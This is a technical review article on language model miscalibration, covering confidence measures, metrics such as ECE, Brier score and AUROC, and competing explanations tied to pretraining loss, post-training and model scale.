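# Competing causal explanations for language model miscalibration and how to test them

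## What miscalibration is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, and writes by drawing one token after another. The model is calibrated when the confidence attached to its answers matches how often they are right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Miscalibration is a systematic departure from that match. Most of the models that people use are overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than their accuracy.

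Calibration is a property of a large set of answers, not of a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that is right 70% of the time and whose confidence is always 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in identifying which answers to distrust. Measuring how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones therefore requires a different metric.

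Researchers have recently begun to use "miscalibration" more broadly. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide it into four kinds. Probabilistic miscalibration occurs when a model's samples don't match a distribution specified in the prompt. For example, GPT-4o may return 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Semantic miscalibration occurs when confidence doesn't track correctness, and distributional miscalibration occurs when outputs cover too narrow a range of acceptable responses. Metacognitive miscalibration occurs when a model misjudges its own competence, for instance when it calls a calculator for a sum it could do unaided. The debate over causes is mainly about semantic miscalibration. Hu and colleagues offer their categories as a diagnosis and make no causal claim for them, so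 failures in different categories may still share a cause.

### Four kinds of confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same answer. The next four paragraphs illustrate this with invented figures for a question that *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses to show its prompt format: who was the first president of the United States? The options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson.

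To measure answer-token confidence, the researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probability of each answer letter as the next token. If B gets 0.92, A 0.05 and C 0.03, the model's answer is B and its confidence is 0.92. This is straightforward only when a single token identifies the answer. For longer answers, researchers have to combine the probabilities of several tokens, often by taking their geometric mean.

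Researchers can measure sampled-answer confidence without lettered options. They ask the model the question 20 times, with the usual sampling randomness, and get "George Washington", "It was Washington" and other wordings. A second model groups the responses by meaning. If 18 of the 20 fall in the Washington group, the confidence is 0.9. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call a match between this share and accuracy "semantic calibration", a narrower use of "semantic" than in the fourfold scheme above.

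Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which measures a model's confidence by asking it to judge an answer. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, such as "George Washington", and asks whether that answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true", for example 0.97. This works with any answer, including a wrong one or one from a different model.

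Stated confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is, such as "99%" or "very high". Researchers have to convert phrases into numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) spaced seven phrases evenly from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". Of the four kinds, this is the one ordinary users see. Users also read hedges and refusals as signs of doubt, though these are harder to score.

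Specifying the kind of confidence may not fully define the measurement, because the result can also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probabilities after different prompts. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Wording probably explains part of the difference. A chat model given a bare question tends to begin with a full sentence, so a two-word answer is improbable there even if it is correct. Token probability measures how likely a string is, which matches how likely the answer is to be correct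 only under suitable prompts.

### From confidence to a score

A reliability diagram is the simplest summary of calibration once each answer has a confidence and has been marked right or wrong. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

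Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the picture to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 75% are right, and 400 answers at 0.6 confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighted by each group's share of the answers (0.6 and 0.4), they come to 0.09 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.11. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident model could have the same ECE. To tell that this model is overconfident, we also have to compare its mean confidence, 0.78, with its accuracy, 0.67.

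The Brier score is computed without bins, as the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

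The three scores reward different things, as the same 1,000 answers show when only the confidence changes:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.11 | 0.226 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 and 0.55, equal to each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.212 | 0.61 |
| 0.67 for every answer | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |

Correcting the two confidence levels removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged, since the order of the answers stays the same. Setting every answer's confidence to the overall accuracy also brings ECE to zero, but it discards the little information the confidence held about individual answers. The Brier score, unlike ECE, penalizes this because it is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

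*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to show that a model with worse calibration can be better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Model A always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. B has a worse ECE, about 0.16 compared with zero for A, but its confidence scores can be used to identify all its errors.

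The best-performing kind of confidence can also depend on the score used. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Sampled-answer confidence had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence did better when scored by how few errors remained among the most confident answers. Fifty questions leave wide margins of error, so neither result establishes a ranking.

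Published ECEs are also calculated in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues counted only the model's top answer and put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and counted the probabilities of all four options. Counting all four options can halve the ECE for the same behaviour. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on four-option questions and is right 75% of the time, the gap for the top answer is 0.15. The other three options share the remaining 0.1 of probability, but one of them is correct 25% of the time, so each has a gap of 0.05 if the errors are spread evenly. The average gap over all four options is then 0.075.

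### How accuracy distorts the comparison

Differences in ECE can also mislead when the models being compared are not equally accurate. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.30 if it is 60% accurate and 0.10 if it is 80% accurate. In both cases its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If confidence is fixed at q and accuracy is a, ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). When q is above one half, higher accuracy lowers the Brier score, and it also lowers ECE if the model is overconfident. In the example, the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The effect also appears in real data, where differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 across 40 comparisons of model pairs.

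Their main remedy is to reweight one model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. To bring the 80% model down to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2, after which both models have the same ECE, 0.30. When Yang and colleagues did this for larger and smaller models of the same family, using stated confidence, the ECE ranking reversed in up to 53% of comparisons. Reweighting treats a strong model's errors as typical of those it would make if it were weaker, but a weaker model would presumably also fail on easier questions. As a check, Yang and colleagues also compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.

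Using AUROC does not fully solve this problem because, as Cacioli notes, it does not adjust for the share of correct answers either. But the direction in which accuracy distorts ECE is known, so if ECE gets worse even though training raises accuracy, the gain in accuracy cannot be the reason.

### The training stages and the GPT-4 result

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example responses. SFT on instructions paired with good answers is called instruction tuning.

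Developers next train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards correct ones.

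The debate began with a 2023 result for GPT-4, a model long since superseded. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) used part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, to compare the model before and after post-training. It measured answer-token confidence, counting the probabilities of all four letters. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007, so its reliability diagram ran almost along the diagonal. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, roughly ten times as large.

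Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprinted the figure in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as evidence that base models are calibrated. Few developers have published comparable results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of what researchers have since learned about the causes of miscalibration therefore comes from smaller models with public weights.

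The GPT-4 comparison does not show what caused the rise in calibration error, because OpenAI changed many things between the two measurements. The model saw new data, learned from a reward model fitted to human preferences, and received further rewards from rule-based classifiers that judged its refusals. It also learned a chat format that a base model lacks. Any of these changes could have caused the rise, or one could have raised the error while another lowered it, for a net result of 0.074. OpenAI labelled the second plot "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm, but the label only identifies the final model and is not evidence that reinforcement learning caused the rise.

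### Six candidate causes and how to tell them apart

Researchers have proposed six explanations:

1. The pretraining loss is what makes a model calibrated in the first place, as Kalai and colleagues argue, so calibration decays once training pursues some other objective.
2. A model that is too small, or that never met the relevant facts, lacks the information it would need to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
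3. Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate responses that answer outright, whether or not the model has the knowledge behind them.
4. The trouble lies in which examples developers select, and better-chosen data would do less harm. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, blamed machine-written examples in particular.
5. Rewards favour confidence, either because raters and reward models prefer responses that sound sure or because right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake.
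6. The format of the exchange, meaning the chat markup and the wording of the request for confidence, inflates the number at the moment of measurement.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and several predict the GPT-4 result equally well. Distinguishing them requires controlled comparisons in which the models or prompts differ only in the suspected cause.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues came close to this for the sixth explanation. They tested six open models in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template, the markup that divides a prompt into user and assistant turns. The step from the first condition to the second isolates post-training as a whole, and the next step isolates the template. For Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, the ECEs on MMLU were:

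| Condition | Answer-token | P(True) | Stated, percentage | Stated, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.275 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.451 |

Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.6% and then 79.3%, which on its own should have lowered the ECE, so the accuracy artefact does not explain the increase. The template adds 0.03 to the error in answer-token confidence but 0.20 to the error in stated percentages, so researchers who measured only one of the two would judge the sixth explanation very differently depending on which they chose.

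In the answer-token test, this design still changed the wording along with the markup. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat prompt contained an instruction to answer one. The comparison between base and post-trained models also combines the effects of everything a developer does in post-training.

Separating the effects of these bundled stages requires models saved at each stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open TÜLU 3 family from base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR, and found that SFT alone raised the rate of high-confidence errors from 0.28% to 1.16%. That rate can rise without a matching rise in ECE. Each stage also used different data, so the data could have contributed to the change as well as the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) kept the data identical while training one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT, DPO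 and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. However, that model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares the three methods' effects on a finished chat model, and a base model might respond differently.

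## The pretraining loss as the source of calibration

A base model learns by minimizing cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of the training text. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so no set of probabilities gives a lower loss on average than the true one. The first of the six explanations, that calibration comes from the pretraining loss and decays under other objectives, depends on this property.

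Suppose that after a certain kind of sentence the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76, because the loss is 2.30 whenever the word is "no". Cross-entropy therefore penalizes the second model for its overconfidence, while accuracy, which counts only whether a model's top choice is right, would be the same for both.

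Sampling can undo the calibration from pretraining without any further training. Many applications use a temperature below 1, which concentrates probability on the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16, so the same model looks overconfident.

### When minimizing a proper loss produces calibration

The true probabilities give the lowest possible loss, but no real model gets that far. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that a model can have the lowest loss available to its type and still be badly calibrated. Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of one of two classes. The classes are equally common, with values spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the first and from −1 to 3 in the second. Between −1 and 1 the true probability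 of either class is exactly one half, and outside that range the class is certain. The best-fitting curve for the second class rises smoothly across the middle, so it is overconfident just below 1, where it is well above the true probability of one half. Predicting one half everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but give a higher loss.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its predictions are uninformative and its loss is far above the minimum. It is perfectly calibrated exactly when no fixed correction to its predictions would lower its expected loss. If its predictions of 0.9 come true 75% of the time, replacing every 0.9 with 0.75 lowers the loss. If predictions at every level come true at the stated rate, each is already the best single value for the cases that receive it, so no fixed correction helps.

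A deep network can compute such a correction with a few extra layers, but logistic regression cannot, because the corrected curve is no longer S-shaped. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a deep network trained until no easy reductions in loss remain should therefore already include the correction. They proved the link between corrections and calibration, including a version for small errors and gradual corrections, but they offer the claim about trained networks as a heuristic.

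Calibration on new data depends on the loss on new data. Many image classifiers from the 2010s were trained with cross-entropy but were still overconfident. They had fitted small datasets almost perfectly, and their loss was much higher on new images than on the training images. Language model developers usually train for about one pass over an enormous corpus and monitor the loss on held-out text, so the two losses stay close. A model trained with a proper loss can therefore still be overconfident if it overfits.

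### The derivation of the calibration gap

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole texts, using the simplest possible correction. They start from a set of plausible strings, each either valid or an error, and assume for simplicity that the training text contains no errors. Let p be the distribution of the training text and p̂ the model's distribution. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between two shares:

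δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Here p̂(A) is the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A) is the share of the training text that does. If strings in A make up 80% of what the model writes and 60% of the training text, δ is 0.2. Anyone with samples of both and access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ.

Now multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, and leave the other strings alone. The probabilities no longer add up to one, so divide all of them by their new total, which is s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A). A share p(A) of the training text has become more probable by the factor s, and all of it has become less probable by the factor in the division. The average loss is therefore

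L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

The derivative with respect to s is −p(A)/s + p̂(A)/(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)). At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the second denominator equals one and the derivative reduces to p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ.

A nonzero δ therefore means that a small change in s would lower the loss. In the example, the slope of the loss is +0.2, so making the strings in A less probable would lower it. The loss is lowest at s = 0.375, which brings the share of A down to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.10 per string. A network with billions of parameters can easily learn this one-number adjustment, so a large δ should be rare after long training on cross-entropy.

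Kalai and colleagues point out that δ is a weaker measure than ECE because it checks only one threshold. A model that gives every plausible string the same probability has learned nothing, but its δ is zero because no string is above the threshold and both shares are therefore zero.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in δ. With prompts, the threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt, which is one third for four-option questions. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, spreads the rest evenly over the other options, and is right 75% of the time on both halves. Only the top answer exceeds the threshold, so δ is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Both are 0.75, so δ is zero, but the ECE is 0.15. δ does detect general overconfidence, the fault most often reported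 in chat models, but it can be small even when there are large errors at particular levels of confidence.

A more serious limitation is that δ compares the model with its training text, not with the truth. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never makes a factual error, but their bound on error rates implies that its δ is large, because it admits ignorance far more often than the training text does. No user would call this system overconfident, so a rise in δ after post-training could be a side effect of teaching a model to abstain. The derivation is therefore evidence about overconfidence only on questions where the training text reliably contains the right answer.

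### Extending the argument to meaning

The derivation treats every string as a separate item, but a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) explained why token-level calibration is not enough. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally calibrated for the next word but writes mostly gibberish. They instead defined calibration over the pieces of information in a text.

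Nakkiran and colleagues extend this to question answering using sampled-answer confidence, which in their theory is the total probability of the largest group of responses with the same meaning. Their central theorem is that this confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction in a certain family can lower the model's cross-entropy. Each correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the confidence level, then renormalizes.

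If a model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, multiplying the probabilities of the strings in the largest group by 0.64 and renormalizing lowers its confidence on those questions to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.02 per question. The rescaling that defines δ uses the same factor at every confidence level, whereas these corrections can lower confidence at 0.9 and raise it at 0.6. They would therefore detect the miscalibration in the four-option example, where the model's errors cancelled out.

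Such a correction is easy to describe but may be hard for a language model to carry out. The model can't set the probability of "Washington" directly. It writes one token at a time, so it has to shift the probability of the first token before the answer exists. Suppose it begins with "George" half the time and with "It" half the time. After "George" the answer is always Washington, and after "It" the answer is Washington 40% of the time, which gives an overall confidence of 0.7. Suppose the correction lowers this to 0.6 by scaling the probabilities of all Washington responses by one factor and those of all other responses by another. The model then has to begin with "George" 43% of the time and with "It" 57% of the time, and answer Washington after "It" only 30% of the time. To get the first token right, it has to estimate how likely each opening is to lead to Washington.

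Nakkiran and colleagues proved that these estimates are enough, because a small calculation at each step turns the original token probabilities into the corrected ones, given the chance that the response will end up in the largest group. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. For example, a model that would answer "Washington" 70% of the time and "Adams" 30% of the time only has to predict that split from the question.

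If the pretraining loss is the source of calibration, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained on rewards or preferences need not be, because their training objective is no longer cross-entropy. Base models that reason step by step may also be miscalibrated, since they often cannot predict the final answer until they have worked through the problem.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

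To check these expectations, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K (grade-school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples that led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and checked whether the most common answer was right. They scored calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on bin edges.

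| Models | Direct answers | Reasoning, GSM8K | Reasoning, OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | nearly all well calibrated | underconfident | underconfident |
| Instruct (post-trained) | many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | underconfident | overconfident |

Base models were calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even though a sentence can be worded in far more ways. They were also calibrated on SimpleQA, whose questions were selected because they were hard for earlier GPT models. This is a demanding test because a model that was always confident would have been badly overconfident on those questions.

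The result for reasoning is more informative about the mechanism because it compares a base model with itself on the same problems. The model was calibrated when it had to answer immediately and miscalibrated when it could reason first. Neither the difficulty of mathematics nor post-training can explain that difference. The two prompts also differed in their instructions and examples, but changing the wording from a phrase to a sentence had done little harm to calibration.

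Reasoning made base models underconfident because confidence here is the share of attempts that give the same answer. When a base model reasons through a GSM8K problem 50 times, the most common answer is almost always right, but it often has only a weak lead over the rest. Suppose a solution has ten steps, with a 5% chance of a slip at each. About 60% of attempts reach the right answer and the others scatter over many wrong ones, so the most common answer is right nearly every time, but with a confidence of only 0.6. For that confidence to be higher, the model would have to predict the result of its reasoning before it began.

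Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K problem in each of the three styles. They then trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to predict the model's final answer from the question alone. For the reasoning style, the adapter had to predict this answer without generating the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out problems, they measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's real answer distribution. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter's predictions were close to that distribution, but not where they were far from it.

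Training this probe requires no correct answers, so it can forecast calibration on questions that nobody has graded. The evidence for it is still limited. It comes from 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family and one dataset, and the poor results came from the reasoning style, with one exception. The exception was the smallest model answering in sentences, which was both hard to predict and poorly calibrated, so the probe identified a case of poor calibration that response style alone would have missed.

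### A check that holds the answers fixed

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found a contrast between base and post-trained models, using a different measure of confidence, the average probability of the tokens in a response. On TriviaQA, the base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 were all better calibrated than the post-trained versions.

They then had the post-trained model write each response and the base model score the same text. Both models are evaluated on the same responses, so accuracy is the same for both and cannot explain a difference in ECE. The table gives the ECE of the post-trained model's probabilities, then that of the base model's.

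| Responses written by | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.173, 0.031 | 0.453, 0.246 | 0.526, 0.296 | 0.107, 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | 0.212, 0.027 | 0.440, 0.230 | 0.446, 0.213 | 0.247, 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.341, 0.112 | 0.556, 0.316 | 0.601, 0.322 | 0.257, 0.039 |

The base model's probabilities fit better in every case, so post-training made calibration worse. But the base model is still far from calibrated on Natural Questions and SQuAD, two other sets of factual questions, where its errors are 0.21 to 0.32. Some of that error probably comes from the measure, since token probability is an imperfect guide to correctness and the base model was scoring text it might not have written. The table is strong evidence that post-training worsens calibration and weaker evidence that base models are calibrated on any question.

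### Gaps in the argument

The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement, which Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved. The nearest result is in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), which Kalai and Nakkiran wrote with three co-authors. Its proof shows that if a network's errors contain a measurable pattern of strength β, adding a correction for it reduces the squared loss by at least β², and a slightly larger network can include that correction. The loss cannot keep falling forever, so networks of only a few sizes can have the lowest loss for their size and still leave such a pattern uncorrected. However, the theorem covers networks whose loss is close to the best possible for their size, and ordinary training may not find them. The two derivations also have overlapping authors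 and grew from the same line of work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

The assumption also has to hold on each set of test questions separately. Trivia is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, and a model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on recipes while being calibrated overall. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that a model can easily identify the kind of question, so a correction for that kind alone is also easy to learn. They make an exception for questions unlike the pretraining text. For example, they expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they did not test it. The exception is reasonable, because a model that reproduces what people write will also reproduce widely held mistakes with confidence. But it makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone can call a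 dataset unusual after a model has failed on it.

Even where the assumption holds, the theory covers only some kinds of calibration. It concerns the confidence in the most common answer. The researchers do not expect the probabilities of all possible answers to match their frequencies, because that would require learning too many corrections. Low loss per token also does not prevent errors from building up over long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that models' output becomes more random than human writing over such lengths. The theory does not cover stated confidence either. When a base model writes "90%", cross-entropy has trained it to predict what a person would have written there. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, left untrained stated confidence out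 of their tests of pretraining checkpoints because early trials had gone badly.

The theory also explains overconfidence less well than the results suggest. It gives conditions under which a model should be calibrated, and reward training removes one of them. This allows miscalibration but doesn't require it, and Nakkiran and colleagues write that their theory "does not preclude" calibration in reward-trained models. The theory also doesn't predict the direction of the error. Once training stops penalizing a gap between confidence and accuracy, a model could become overconfident or, like some instruct models on GSM8K, underconfident. Explaining why overconfidence is more common requires a further claim about what the new objective favours. For example, a model rewarded for each right answer does best by always giving its most likely answer. That claim belongs to the explanation based on rewards,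 so the two may be parts of one explanation.

As with GPT-4, comparing base and instruct models cannot show whether the loss is responsible, because the models differ in more than the loss. In these tests, the instruct models also received their prompts in a chat template, with explicit formatting instructions added to the solved examples. The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show that the template cannot be the whole explanation, but the training data and the objective still change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

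Supervised fine-tuning could help separate them, because it introduces new data but keeps the cross-entropy loss, but the results conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B stayed better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which fits the theory. Tan and colleagues found that every stage of Olmo 2's post-training made calibration worse, including fine-tuning, which kept the proper loss.

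## Model size and missing knowledge as causes

The argument from the pretraining loss assumes that a network can learn the corrections that would make it calibrated. The second explanation is that a miscalibrated model could not learn them, because it was too small or its training data lacked the relevant facts. To give one answer a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.5, a model needs an internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, and that signal requires capacity and knowledge. If this explanation is right, larger models trained on more text should become calibrated without special effort by their developers.

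This reasoning has a gap, because a model with no such signal can still be calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Weakness therefore directly explains poor discrimination, but it explains overconfidence only if the model also fails to learn its overall accuracy, which is much simpler to learn.

### Errors that a calibrated model must make

Kalai and colleagues calculated how many errors missing knowledge causes in a calibrated model. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where nothing in the question helps to predict the answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of examples, N. If eight of ten birthday statements concern two celebrities and the other two each concern a person mentioned nowhere else, sr is 0.2.

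The singleton rate estimates how much the text leaves out. A result that goes back to Alan Turing shows that the share of observations that have occurred only once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has not seen. For those people, the model can only guess among 365 dates.

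The theorem holds for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ is the calibration gap from the previous section. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and a billion training examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.005 each, so a model with no calibration gap gets at least 19% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of no more than about 20% in the billion-example case, so the 19% minimum cannot be raised much.

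These errors need not involve overconfidence. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates has a sampled-answer confidence of about 0.3% and is right about 0.3% of the time. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, and only the disagreement between them showed any sign of doubt.

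Limited capacity can also cause errors without miscalibration. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He". If the two sentences are equally common and their correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", Kalai and colleagues prove that every trigram model produces the wrong ending at least half the time. The best trigram model gives each ending a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated.

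The explanation is more plausible when a model's limitation also hides how hard the question is. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3, so it must have given one of these wrong answers at least half the time. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. One question is little evidence about calibration, but if a model fails in this way on a whole class of questions, its sampled-answer confidence will be too high on that class because of a limitation of the model.

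### The early evidence for scale

The best evidence that scale improves calibration comes from Zhu and colleagues (2023), who tested eight base models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight had trained on the same text in the same order, so this is a good controlled comparison of size. In each test, they measured confidence as the probability of the predicted token.

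The effect of size depended on the task. When the models predicted the next token at random points in ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. When they predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, which tests factual memory, accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size. On MMLU, where the measure was answer-token confidence, no model was much more accurate than chance, but ECE fell steadily as size increased.

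The MMLU result is the most useful of the three because accuracy hardly changed, so better accuracy cannot have produced the lower ECE. Instead, confidence settled into a lower and narrower range in the larger models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their own capability. A simpler explanation could be that the larger models' confidence had moved closer to 0.25 for every answer, which is calibrated for a model that performs at chance on four-option questions. This would require no information about which questions they could answer. The result is good evidence that scale can reduce overconfidence in answer letters, but not that it gives a model a better signal about individual answers.

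Longer training had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues followed a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through checkpoints from step 256 to step 143,000. On ordinary text, ECE dropped early and stayed low while accuracy continued to rise, so a model can be calibrated long before it has finished learning. On factual names, the checkpoints before step 1,000 were very poorly calibrated. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed while ECE fell, although ECE rose again at the last checkpoint. The researchers mention overfitting as a possible reason, but they had no later checkpoints to test this.

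In further tests, ECE fell steadily as model size increased in the Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and OPT families, but the original LLaMA family had exceptions. Zhu and colleagues concluded that factors other than scale may affect the trend.

### Sampled answers from base models

Later work on open-ended questions did not find the same benefit from scale. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for all the models they tested, using accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often do not publish training details. For base models that answered directly, accuracy did not correlate with the calibration error of sampled-answer confidence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This agrees with their theory, in which calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers and does not explicitly depend on size.

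Accuracy set an upper limit on calibration error among the overconfident configurations, most of which were post-trained models. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has a confidence of 1, so its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. Below that limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error. They also found little relation among the underconfident configurations, except that the error tended to shrink as accuracy approached 100%.

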